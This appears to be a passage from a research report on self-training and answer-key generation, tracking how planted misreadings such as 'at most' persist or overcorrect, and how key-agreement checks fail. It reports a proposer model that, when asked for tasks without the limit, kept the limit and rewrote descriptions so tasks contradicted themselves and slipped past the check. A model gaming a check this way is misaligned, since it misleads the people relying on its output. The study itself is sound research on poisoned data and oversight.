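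*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while models trained on their own majority answers. Across the main analysis, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from wrong to right. Once a wrong answer had won the vote for long enough, the correct one rarely recovered. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of the problems, but Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% because it already answered most of them correctly. A planted misreading removes the protection of that initial accuracy on the questions it affects.

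Adding models from other developers doesn't always show whether the models or the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a multiple-choice science question where all four tested models answered D, but the key was B. It lists shared misconceptions and faulty questions as possible reasons for such agreement.

### Corrections that introduce another error

Training on correct keys fixed the "at most" error on the questions that exposed it, but also introduced a new mistake. For example, when asked how many values in the same list (12, 5, 9, 3, 7) are at most 8, the trained model often also counted 9, the next value above the limit, and answered 4. The correct answer is 3 under both readings of "at most", since 8 isn't in the list.

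In the run that reached 88% on "at most", the share of answers to questions of this kind that were too high rose from 7% to 46% over six rounds. By the third round, the model overcounted in 78% of samples when the next larger value was one above the limit, but in only about 30% when it was further away. It never overcounted when the list had no larger value. The error appeared in all four runs that used the original model's keys, and in none of the runs that used the proposer's own keys or had no such tasks.

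The training problems could not rule out the new mistake. Of the 10,924 "at most" tasks that the proposers wrote in runs with correct keys, only four had a limit that was missing from the list. From the rest, a solver could learn to include values equal to the limit, or it could learn to count up to the nearest value at or above the limit. Both rules give the right answer whenever the limit is in the list.

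Selecting training examples only by their final answers may have contributed. Of the 840 solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could analyse, 95 included a value above the limit and still reached the correct total. The planted data may also have contributed, because the list always included the limit. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Executed keys had similar side effects on natural errors, though less consistently. The base model often gave the wrong remainder when dividing a negative number in Python. For −7 % 3, the correct answer is 2, but the model's usual mistake gives −1. Adding the divisor, 3, corrects that mistake. After training on executed keys, the model also added the divisor when there was no remainder, giving 9 instead of 0 for −90 % 9. This happened in 29% to 38% of samples, compared with 10% before training, but one control run reached 19% without seeing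 any task that exposed the original error. Some corrections to rounding also went too far, but in only one of two runs.

A test made only of questions that expose the old error would not detect any of this. In the six-round run, the model's accuracy on those "at most" questions rose from 3% to 88%, but on 50 questions whose limit was missing from the list, its correct answers fell from 37 to 23.

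### Asking the proposer for missing cases

Chauhan and colleagues tried to fix this in two further runs by asking for tasks in which the limit isn't in the list. The proposer still included the limit in all 2,061 of the resulting tasks that they could check.

The proposer often put the request into the description instead. Some descriptions said the limit did not appear in the list when it did, so the tasks contradicted themselves and had no settled answer. Others said the limit did not count. For the list above and a limit of 7, that changes the correct answer from 3 to 2, which is also the answer the misreading gives. A separate program written from that description would also return 2, so an independent key no longer corrects the solver.

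This also made an automatic check fail. When the limit is missing, both readings give the same count, so the original model's key and the proposer's key should agree. Chauhan and colleagues therefore used agreement between the keys to identify the tasks they wanted. Every selected task they could check was the wrong kind. One of the two runs trained on 51 to 83 of them per round, even though the solver had succeeded on all eight attempts. Looking for the limit in the list would have caught the mistake immediately.

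The planted examples caused part of the failure. In a single round without training, the original model left the limit out of 27% of the tasks it wrote for the same requests. But it also added clauses that changed or contradicted the question, so the planted misreading did not cause that problem.

### Finding an independent key writer

The original model was an unusually good choice for writing keys because it was known to lack the planted errors. Chauhan and colleagues therefore treat its results as an upper limit on what a separate key writer can do. They didn't test a weaker model or one from another family. In the runs with the weak misreadings, even the original model counted from zero on 26% to 34% of the counting tasks, which gave those tasks wrong keys.

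The experiment also used only one small model and short runs, with 76 to 466 training examples per round for the misread phrases and their neutral companions. The planted examples followed narrow templates, whereas a natural misconception may affect only some wordings, which would give the solver more chances to succeed. It is not known how often errors as uniform as the counting one occur in larger training loops.

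*BenchEvolver* (2026) checks generated programming tasks by comparing three answers to the public examples: one from the reference solution, one from a slow but simple program written from the problem statement alone, and one from a model that reads only the statement. If the answers differ, the system repairs the task or one of the programs, and it rejects the task if three repair attempts don't resolve the disagreement. This should catch a reference solution that doesn't match the problem statement. But if a model that counts from zero produced all three answers, they would agree on 7.

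Using different models reduces that risk by an uncertain amount. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options. If two models that both erred had chosen among those options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed substantially more often. Models tended to share more errors if they had the same developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate. A stronger model may therefore write answer keys with fewer mistakes, but a strong solver may share a larger fraction of them. The keys still need checking on questions chosen to expose particular misconceptions, including questions the solver hasn't yet failed.
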